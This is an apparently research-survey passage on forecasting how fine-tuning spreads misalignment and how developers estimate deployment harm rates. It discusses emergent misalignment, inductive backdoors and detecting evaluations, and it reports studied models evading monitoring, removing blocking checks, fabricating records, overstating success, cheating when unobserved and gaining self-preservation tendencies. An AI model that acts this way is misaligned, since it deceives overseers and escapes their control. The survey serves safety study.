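| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The directions were similar when both datasets were ordinary conversation and much less similar when one was code. Removing the wrong direction could also increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

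These results refute the claim that one direction found this way works for every dataset. The models may still have something else in common. The difference between two sets of answers includes style and content as well as harmfulness, so a direction taken from a model trained on code may partly reflect how often it writes code.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared parts of the network in three versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained on medical advice, one on financial advice and one on sports advice. For each version, they ranked the attention heads by how far each moved the activations along that version's misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three versions. Replacing the outputs of a version's top five heads with those of the original model reduced the rate of misaligned answers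 from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect or none.

This is good evidence of a shared mechanism, although the final test used only nine prompts and all three datasets consist of advice. Li and colleagues also found similar directions for advice datasets, so a test that included insecure code would better distinguish the two accounts.

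### A change of persona

A popular explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model play a different character. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to find "misaligned persona" features that can increase or reduce emergent misalignment. Runjin Chen and colleagues obtained "persona vectors" by comparing a model's activations when told to be evil with its activations when told to be kind, and reported that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along these vectors. If this explanation is right, a developer could forecast the change by working out what sort of character would write the training answers.

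The persona account explains the result about requested code well. An assistant that slips a security flaw into a user's program seems malicious, while one that writes a flawed program on request is only following instructions. The distance forecast explains this result less well because it measures only the prompts. Two datasets with identical prompts would give the same distances even if one had harmful answers and the other helpful ones. The method can therefore forecast where a harmful change will be strongest only if the forecaster already has reason to expect one.

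Li and colleagues argue against the persona account on the grounds that if a fine-tuned model had simply become an evil character, it should behave like a model that has been told to be one. They measured the correlation between distance and harmfulness for four models, using all 2,000 prompts from the original sample.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
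| Fine-tuned on insecure code | −0.856 | −0.644 | −0.645 | −0.836 |
| Told to be evil | −0.079 | −0.280 | −0.663 | +0.693 |
| Shown eight evil answers | +0.228 | −0.005 | +0.773 | +0.720 |

Only fine-tuning gave a strong negative correlation in all four models. This also shows that the main result didn't depend on selecting the 822 prompts. The correlation for models told to be evil averaged −0.08, but it varied widely between models. For Olmo, the instruction produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning did, while for Gemma it produced a strong positive one.

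The comparison is evidence against the simplest version of the persona account, in which the whole model switches character. It doesn't rule out a version in which the model adopts the character more fully when a prompt resembles the training data, because that would produce the same correlation with distance.

### Small changes in wording

The distance forecast failed when the researchers changed a prompt without changing its meaning. They made 200 versions of each of Betley and colleagues' eight original test questions by adding random tokens to the end. For a typical question, the harmfulness scores of the different versions varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. The correlation between distance and harmfulness was only −0.06 to −0.12 across the three models tested. The forecast was no more reliable when they paraphrased the questions.

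They then fitted a direction to the data. Let xᵢ be the original model's average activations over its answer to prompt i, and yᵢ the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answer to the same prompt. The direction v minimises

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( (x_i - \mu)^\top v - y_i \big)^2 + \alpha \|v\|^2,$$

where μ is now the corresponding average for the training data and α limits the size of v. The forecast for a new prompt is (x − μ)ᵀv. Li and colleagues fitted v on the Chatbot Arena prompts and tested it on the altered questions. The correlations with harmfulness were between 0.53 and 0.75 for added tokens and between 0.33 and 0.42 for paraphrases.

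So the effects of rewording are partly predictable, but this method requires harmfulness scores from the fine-tuned model. It therefore lacks the distance forecast's main advantage, which is being available before fine-tuning.

### Which traits change together

Fine-tuning can change traits other than harmfulness. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking, cooperation and a tendency to claim sentience. They trained three models to show more of one trait at a time, using 50 example answers for each trait, and measured how the other traits changed. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (not trained as an assistant), and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B.

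Some side effects were unwelcome. Training for cooperation made the models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Training them to claim sentience increased self-preservation.

Hunter and colleagues then compared several ways of forecasting these side effects. The figures are rank correlations between the forecast and the measured change, across pairs of traits.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
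|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the model to show the trait, without training it | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training the same model for other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to teach no trait in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |

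Claude Opus 5.5, a recent language model from Anthropic, could read the trait definitions and test questions but not the results. Its forecasts were no better when it was told to follow a particular theory, such as the persona account, than when it could use any method. It made one set of forecasts for all three models, which limited its accuracy because the models didn't all react in the same way. Even allowing for that limit, it did much worse than a forecast copied from the other models' results.

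The third row shows how much of the change was unrelated to the trait being trained. A forecaster could reach 0.58 by assuming that each new round of fine-tuning would have the same side effects as the previous ones. In Qwen3.5-9B, these shared side effects made the model more like the version that had not been trained as an assistant. Fine-tuning of almost any kind may partly undo the assistant training.

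The second row may be the most practical result for a developer. Writing an instruction takes almost no effort and gives a moderately good forecast before any training. The best forecast requires first fine-tuning other models on the same data, which can still be worthwhile if they are much smaller than the model the developer wants to train.

Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the side effects vary between seeds. Some pairs of traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, are closely related by definition, which makes part of the forecasting task easy. An example chosen to show one trait usually shows hints of others, so the training data may have directly taught some of what looks like a side effect.

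### One line for several models

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a relation like the one in *Accuracy on the Line*. They fine-tuned five models from several families to give unsafe advice on one topic, then measured how often each did so on that topic and on others. For a given pair of topics, the models again lay close to a straight line on the probit scale. If the line had a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −0.5, for example, a model that gave unsafe advice about medicine 50% of the time would do so about home repairs 31% of the time. A model with a rate of 90% for medicine would have a rate of 56% for home repairs.

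Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved models along the line, so these settings reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that varying how the learning rate changed during training did not give much better behaviour on other questions for the same success in learning the training data.

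The line changed when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only part of the network. For medical advice and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. A developer who trains only the last layers would therefore overestimate the spread by using a line from fully trained models.

The line explained a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe advice for models that were not used to draw it. For sycophancy, which the researchers studied in the same way, it explained 94%, and models were about as sycophantic on new topics as on the one they were trained on. One exception was OLMo-3-7B when the training topic was extreme sports and the new one was medicine. Its slope was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models, so a forecast based on those models would have greatly overestimated how fast its unsafe medical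 advice increased.

All these tests involved questions about different topics. Askin and colleagues' results suggest that misalignment spreads more easily between topics than between tasks, so the lines may be less reliable when a model moves from giving advice to writing programs.

### What must stay the same

The forecasts need different information, and each depends on something carrying over to the new case.

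| Forecast | Information needed | Assumption about new prompts | Assumption about new datasets | Assumption about new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | The original model and the training prompts | They differ in meaning, not just wording | The answers teach a harmful behaviour that can spread | The same measure and a similar layer work |
| Shared direction | A direction from another fine-tuned model | Harmful answers use the same direction | They have a similar format | They start from the same original model |
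| Results from other models | The same fine-tuning on other models | They test the same traits | The data and training method are the same | They react in similar ways |
| Claude's forecast | Definitions of the traits and the test questions | They measure the traits as defined | The examples show the intended trait | They react in the same way as one another |
| Line between topics | Rates for earlier models on both topics, and for the new model on the training topic | They cover the same two topics | They teach the same behaviour on the same training topic | They lie on the same line, with the same layers trained |

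The line requires the new model's rate on the training topic, so it usually gives a forecast after fine-tuning but before testing on the new topic. To make a forecast before fine-tuning, a developer would have to assume that rate.

Only the forecast from a shared direction relies on a cause of the output. The distance forecast and the line between topics don't identify causes of either kind, so they are further counterexamples to the strong claim.

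### Whether one new test predicts another

Developers can test a fine-tuned model on only some kinds of unfamiliar prompt, but they want to draw conclusions about the rest. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether such conclusions are justified for natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on one dataset and tested them on seven others at many points during training.

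Results on two unfamiliar datasets may rise together because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each score from the model's accuracy on the familiar data and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. They checked whether these differences were correlated between datasets. A positive correlation would mean that a model that does better than expected on one unfamiliar dataset also tends to do so on the other.

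The correlations between results on different datasets followed no consistent pattern. Two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent. After training on one dataset, the largest OPT model averaged 86.0% accuracy over three runs on a second dataset and 49.7% on a third, where guessing would give 50%.

This is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' lines, which predict behaviour on a new topic from behaviour on the training topic. Boglioni and colleagues removed that source of information and tested whether anything useful was left. For a developer, a surprisingly good result on one unfamiliar test is therefore weak evidence about the next. The study covers only one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that the same is true of harmful behaviour.

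A harmful behaviour may also appear only under a condition that no test includes. According to Hunter and colleagues, models trained to write insecure code only when a certain trigger is present become misaligned only when that trigger appears. Someone who inspected those models' training data could at least find the trigger.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, which Jan Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues published in December 2025, describes a harder case. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator instead. They call this an inductive backdoor because the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising, and neither has to appear in the training data.

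The distance forecast would probably miss such a case, because it did worst on small changes in wording, and a prompt that mentions 1984 can be almost identical to one that mentions another year. Someone who knew the films might have guessed what would happen, but only if they had thought to ask about that year.

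## Which assumptions a forecast from internal representations can defend

The forecasts for fine-tuned models mostly rank prompts or traits, but before a release a developer also needs to estimate how often the model will act harmfully once people are using it. This is task (b), in which the weights are fixed and nobody has the future inputs. Internal representations can help, because a developer can compute a model's activations on any input without knowing the correct answer. A simple forecast from activations needs four assumptions, some much easier to defend than others.

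### A worked forecast

Suppose a company is about to release a coding agent, and the harm in question is that the agent gets round a restriction without permission. A probe on the agent's activations detects whether it has run into an obstacle, such as a file it isn't allowed to change. Write z for the internal features that the company measures. Here z sorts inputs into ordinary and obstructed ones. In tests, the agent acted harmfully on 0.1% of ordinary inputs and 5% of obstructed ones. Since 98% of the test inputs were ordinary, the overall rate was

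$$0.98 \times 0.1\% + 0.02 \times 5\% \approx 0.2\%.$$

Customers will give the agent longer and messier tasks than the testers did. The company expects 67% of their inputs to be ordinary and 30% to be obstructed, with the other 3% unlike anything in the tests. If q_g is the share of group g in deployment and r_g is its tested harm rate, the forecast is

$$R = \sum_g q_g\, r_g + q_{new}\, r_{new}, \qquad 0 \le r_{new} \le 1.$$

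The two tested groups contribute 0.67 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 5%, or about 1.6%. The company knows nothing about the harm rate on the new inputs, so those inputs could add anything from zero to three percentage points. The forecast is therefore 1.6% to 4.6%, or 8 to 23 times the rate in the tests.

This is the importance reweighting used earlier for X-rays, applied to groups of activations. The formula holds as long as the harm rate in each group stays the same, even if z doesn't cause the harm.

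Chance variation widens the range. If only 200 of the company's 10,000 tests were obstructed, and 10 of those 200 ended in harm, the true rate of harm for obstructed inputs could easily be anywhere from 2.4% to 9%. Their contribution to the forecast could then be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.7%. The company can easily reduce this uncertainty by running more obstructed tests, because the tests don't have to match the mix of inputs in deployment. With 5,000 obstructed tests, it would know the contribution to within about 0.2 percentage points.

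More tests of the same kind don't help with the assumptions, which are:

1. The company can estimate or bound how common each group will be in deployment.
2. The harm rate within each group stays about the same.
3. No unmeasured feature switches the harmful behaviour on.
4. The company can recognise inputs that are unlike anything it tested.

### How common each kind of input will be

If the company can only say that 20% to 40% of inputs will be obstructed, the forecast becomes 1.1% to 5.1%. Rough bounds on the frequencies are therefore enough to bound the forecast. Developers can test such bounds by using the traffic from one release to forecast the traffic of the next.

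Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this point in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they used the share of bad replies as their forecast for the newer model. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at how it had behaved in use, and made similar forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

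Their method also let them separate two sources of error. When they compared GPT-5.4's replies to old conversations with its replies to conversations from its own release, the rate of each kind of misbehaviour differed by a factor of at most about 2.5, so the change in traffic between releases was a fairly modest problem. Forecasts based on older public conversations, from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic.

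These were releases of similar chatbots to similar users. Williams and colleagues warn that the results are not evidence about a sudden change in what a model can do, such as access to new tools, which could bring inputs absent from earlier traffic. An agent's actions also affect which inputs it receives next. But this assumption can support a bounded claim about a routine upgrade.

### Whether the rates stay the same

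If the weights are fixed, the probability of each output given the complete input can't change, as with task (a). The harm rate within a group can still change, because the mix of inputs in the group may shift. An action may also have worse consequences in a new setting. For example, deleting a file does more damage if there is no backup.

The developer can test a choice of z by measuring the rate for the same group in several past releases or products, and rejecting the choice if the rate varies too much. Invariant causal prediction applies the same test to sets of variables. The developer should then forecast the rates for the next release and check the forecasts afterwards.

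Across 60 forecasts for three models, Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour, both on a logarithmic scale. When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. Individual forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall, because many of the rates had hardly changed.

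The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of this error came from slight differences between the simulation and the real product, not from new kinds of conversation. Those differences changed the same model's rate by more than a factor of ten.

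Those forecasts concern kinds of misbehaviour, not groups of activations. There is less reason to trust rates tied to an internal feature, because the feature's meaning can change along with the inputs. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a sparse-autoencoder feature for refusing requests that was found in chat-formatted text but failed to generalise when the same model read ordinary web text. They argue that a claim about a model's internals should count as evaluation only if it can be proved wrong, can be replicated, and predicts something new. Few features have passed all three tests. At present this assumption mostly supports rankings, such as that obstructed inputs are riskier than ordinary ones, or that one kind of misbehaviour is more common than another.

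### Features that nobody measured

The third assumption is a special case of the second, but it needs its own tests because a rate can be stable in every past release and then jump. Suppose the agent acts harmfully on ordinary inputs only when they contain some trigger, and always does so then. If one ordinary input in a thousand contains the trigger, the harm rate is 0.1%. If the trigger appears in 10% of ordinary inputs after release, the rate for that group rises to 10%, even though z is the same as before.

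A limit on such changes gives a limit on the harm. If no kind of input within a group becomes more than k times as common as it was in testing, the group's harm rate can rise to at most k times the tested rate. With k = 3, the upper end of the worked forecast is

$$0.67 \times 0.3\% + 0.30 \times 15\% + 3\% \approx 7.7\%.$$

A developer can use this bound without knowing which hidden features matter, but no finite k covers a trigger that never occurred in testing.

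One way to look for unmeasured switches is to split each group by further features and compare the harm rates of the parts. Another is to search for inputs that cause harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes giving AI agents a lot of computing power to change a task repeatedly until a model misbehaves. This process revealed models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and fabricated records to replace lost ones. Each finding shows that a switch exists. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the right input may not have been tried.

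Random sampling is even less useful for rare triggers. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 30 million conversations.

Some triggers may be practically impossible to find. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect by running the classifier on chosen inputs. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a backdoor by accident, but an inductive backdoor like the one in the *Terminator* experiment doesn't require any cryptographic construction.

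In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI reported no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly "flip a switch" and begin seriously harmful scheming. It also warned that test results might be distorted because models were getting better at recognising tests. Even the ideal observer could not use an agent's past behaviour to predict its choice after an unknown change, and a record of good behaviour has the same weakness here. Nothing yet supports a numerical bound on harm from triggers absent from testing.

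### Recognising inputs unlike anything tested

The 3% in the worked forecast depends on a detector that flags unfamiliar activations. Evaluators can test such a detector by leaving out a whole kind of input, such as every task involving databases, and checking how many of those inputs it flags. If it flags only 80% of unfamiliar inputs and raises no false alarms, the true share of unfamiliar inputs is 3.75%. The detector misses the extra 0.75%, and including them raises the upper end of the forecast from 4.6% to about 5.3%.

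A detector can also be too sensitive. One like the network that identified hospital systems from X-rays would probably flag almost every image from a new hospital as new. Almost all the deployment data would then count as untested, and the forecast would be close to "between 0% and 100%". A useful detector has to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour, so whoever builds it needs some idea of which ones do.

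The opposite mistake, missing a novel input, is harder to notice. If a trigger such as the year 1984 barely changes z, no detector that uses z alone will flag it. Tests with held-out inputs can therefore support claims only about the kinds of novelty that somebody thought to hold out. For other kinds, a novelty score can only help decide which inputs people should look at first.

### Models that recognise tests

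Inputs look like tests much more often in testing than in deployment. If a model acts on that difference, the third assumption fails. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. The three sets of figures below come from different measurements, so they can't be compared.

| Model | What researchers counted | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal readouts linked the recognition of a test to a choice the model made | 43% | – |
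| Six OpenAI models | The model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | A separate copy of the model, asked directly, classified the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |

The first row is from Anthropic's November 2026 system card, as reported in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The rates for three earlier Claude models were 32%, 35% and 36%. The second row is from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), with the percentages as given in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The third row is from Williams and colleagues.

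The last row indicates how large k can be. At most 1.1% of the transcripts from any group of traditional tests passed as real use, compared with about 94.6% of the real conversations, so inputs that don't look like tests are at least 86 times as common in deployment as in testing. With k = 86, the bound on the harm rate for ordinary inputs rises from 0.1% to 8.6%, and the bound for obstructed inputs exceeds 100%. The figures show only that the model can tell tests from real use when asked. It may not do so while working, but the bound is useless without evidence about whether it does.

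Many recent models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on this task and found AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of three companies' model families. However, every tested model judged real conversations written by some models to be more like real use than those written by others. The AUCs therefore depended partly on which models' conversations the researchers had collected, and could change with a different collection.

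How recognising a test affects a model's behaviour is harder to predict than whether the model can recognise one. Hsu and Arnesen compared how often agents respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real coding work. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae, although many people would expect models to behave better when they recognise a test. A model's belief about the test's aim seemed to matter more than whether it recognised a test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the task. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong aim moved the results in opposite directions.

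In a small experiment on another company's models, one model behaved better when told it was being tested, which is the effect people usually fear. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the sign of the error seems to depend on the model and the test, so correcting test results by a fixed amount would be unwise.

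Researchers can also intervene on the representation itself. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic suppressed features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. This is consistent with recognising a test having restrained the model, although suppressing a feature can also disrupt its other functions. The experiment directly tests the third assumption for one suspected switch, and developers could repeat it for others.

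Another option is to include in z whether the model recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 60% of tests and acts harmfully in 0.5% of those and 2% of the rest, for an overall rate of 1.1%. If it suspects a test in 5% of real cases, the reweighted forecast for real use is 1.9%. This works only if the readout of recognition is accurate and the unrecognised tests otherwise resemble real use. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but gives little or no estimate of how that changes its behaviour, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation.

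More realistic tests are probably the best remedy. In Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations, all three measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. Even if the model had labelled simulated conversations as tests 2.6 times as often as real ones, 86% would still have passed as real, and k would be only 1.1 for this feature. Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because a single inconsistent reply from a simulated tool can reveal the test. OpenAI reports that models that did better in Hsu and Arnesen's test tended to do better in real use. Even a test that models recognise can therefore help to rank them, though it gives the wrong rate for each.

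### Answers that people can't check

So far the forecast has depended on people being able to tell whether an action was harmful. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes what happens when they can't.

In the main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may have represented internally that the diamond is gone, even though the people see nothing wrong. The goal is to train a "reporter" that reads the AI's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", but people can train it only on cases where they know the answer.

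Two reporters fit all of those cases. One translates what the AI represents about the diamond. The other reports what a person watching the camera would believe. In every training case, what people believe is also true, just as every tumour image had the scanner mark. When the thief uses the picture, the first reporter answers "no" and the second answers "yes". A probe for harmful actions has the same problem if people labelled its training data. It may learn to detect actions that people would recognise as harmful, and so miss harmful actions that would fool them.

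Better sensors or more careful reviewers would add cases in which simple human judgement is wrong, which would rule out the crudest version of the second reporter. But a reporter that predicts what the careful reviewers would believe still fits, so the problem remains in cases that fool them too. ARC also considered favouring the simpler or faster reporter. If the AI represents the world very differently from people, translating its representation could be more complicated than predicting a person's beliefs, in which case this preference would select the wrong reporter.

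Experiments so far are more encouraging than the worst case. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. Simple probes on the middle layers still usually recovered the right answer, even on questions harder than those used to train the probes. The researchers knew the answers to these harder questions, so the experiment only covers cases that are difficult but checkable. It supports using such a probe to rank a model's answers and investigating the lowest-ranked ones. For questions that nobody can check, nothing yet shows whether a probe tracks the truth or what people would believe.

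### Natural abstractions

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed a hypothesis that would help with both this problem and the stability of z. He suggests that the world has natural abstractions, which are high-level concepts such as "tree" that summarise the information relevant to things far away. He expects many different minds to learn the same ones because they are useful for prediction. If "the diamond is in the vault" is such a concept, most capable networks should represent it in a fairly simple form, and its meaning should stay the same when the setting changes.

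There is some evidence for convergence. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that networks trained separately on images and on text represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. Someone who accepts the convergence hypothesis can argue that a concept a probe finds in several separately trained networks is more likely to be a real feature of the world than an accident of one training run.

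But networks can converge on a concept that is wrong for the task. The ten networks for tissue images all encoded the medical centre, which is a real feature of the world but no use in diagnosing cancer. "What a person would believe" is also a natural concept, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect one of ARC's two reporters over the other. The parenthesis networks learned different rules from the same data when only the random seed changed. Counting and nesting are both natural rules, so knowing that a network has learned a natural rule doesn't tell us which one. We can currently use the hypothesis to rank probes by how far to trust them, but not yet to bound an error rate.

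### How a developer argues from tests to deployment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a company combines such evidence. It distinguishes severe misalignment that is pervasive from misalignment that depends on context, and argues for different conclusions about each.

The conclusion is that pervasive, undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely". The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, from training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, from how the models covered were trained, and from an assessment of their behaviour. Testing is good evidence here because a problem that shows up in most situations should show up in a sample of them.

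For undiscovered misalignment that depends on context, the report claims only that the expected harm is low. It separately claims that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe. Including safeguards is sensible because the third assumption rules out context-dependent misalignment, and if that assumption fails, a monitor may still catch the misaligned behaviour.

The second layer also needs an assumption, that the monitor misses the same share of harmful actions in deployment as in tests. Suppose up to 4.6% of an agent's actions are harmful and the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions in tests. If that rate holds in deployment, at most 0.46% of actions are both harmful and undetected. If the agent misbehaves mainly where the monitor is weak, the figure could be as high as 4.6%. Anthropic lists related limitations in the report: models might have stronger covert capabilities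 and recognise tests more often than it believes, and they might change suddenly with scale.

System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, often argue by comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, notes that the company had rated Fable 5, an earlier and more capable model, as a very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying signs. This approach saves effort, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier rating. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put the risk of catastrophic harm at "low rather than very low", citing increased uncertainty after models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

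Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the November release kept the rating of low, although the new models suspected tests more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, so it also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testers and interpretability research. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company intends to keep several parallel lines of argument. These help most when they can't all fail for the same reason. A model that can detect Anthropic's tests may also detect an outside tester's, so transcripts of real internal work are the more independent check.

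### Empirical and worst-case standards

Researchers disagree about how well these assumptions must be defended. In ARC's report, a proposed method fails if anyone can describe a plausible way training could go that would defeat it. Other researchers are willing to start by assuming that a regularity that has held so far will continue, or by assuming natural abstractions, and to revise the assumption when it fails.

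The worked forecast applies the empirical standard to 97% of the inputs, assuming that their harm rates will carry over, and the worst-case standard to the other 3%. Applying the worst case to every input would give a range of 0% to 100%, while assuming that the new inputs were like the rest would give a forecast of 1.6%. The practical dispute is over which standard to apply to which inputs.

An advantage of the empirical standard is that developers can check their forecasts and improve them. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstating success and of evading monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. At that rate, chance variation in a sample of this size is only about 0.3 percentage points either way, so a developer would soon notice a wrong forecast and could correct it. A worst-case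 standard also counts failures that training may never produce, such as that of the network built to look invariant on almost all its training data. No current method for training large language models meets that standard, so a developer who insisted on it could not release any such model.

The case for worst-case guarantees is that some failures can't be corrected afterwards, and that a good record is least informative about the systems people worry about most. A model that can recognise tests may behave differently outside them. OpenAI itself writes that evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. ARC's approach also lets researchers find a flaw in a proposal on paper, before anyone has built the system that would exhibit it.

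For frequent and reversible harms, the empirical standard is clearly better. A developer can tolerate a forecast of calculator hacking that is 21 times too low, because it will find out within weeks. Suppose the harm is catastrophic, the forecast is one case in 10 million, and people hold 100 million conversations with the model. The forecast implies ten catastrophes, and if it were also 21 times too low, there would be 210. To justify expecting fewer than one, the developer would have to show that the true rate is below one in 100 million, which is far too rare for the simulations of one million conversations to detect.
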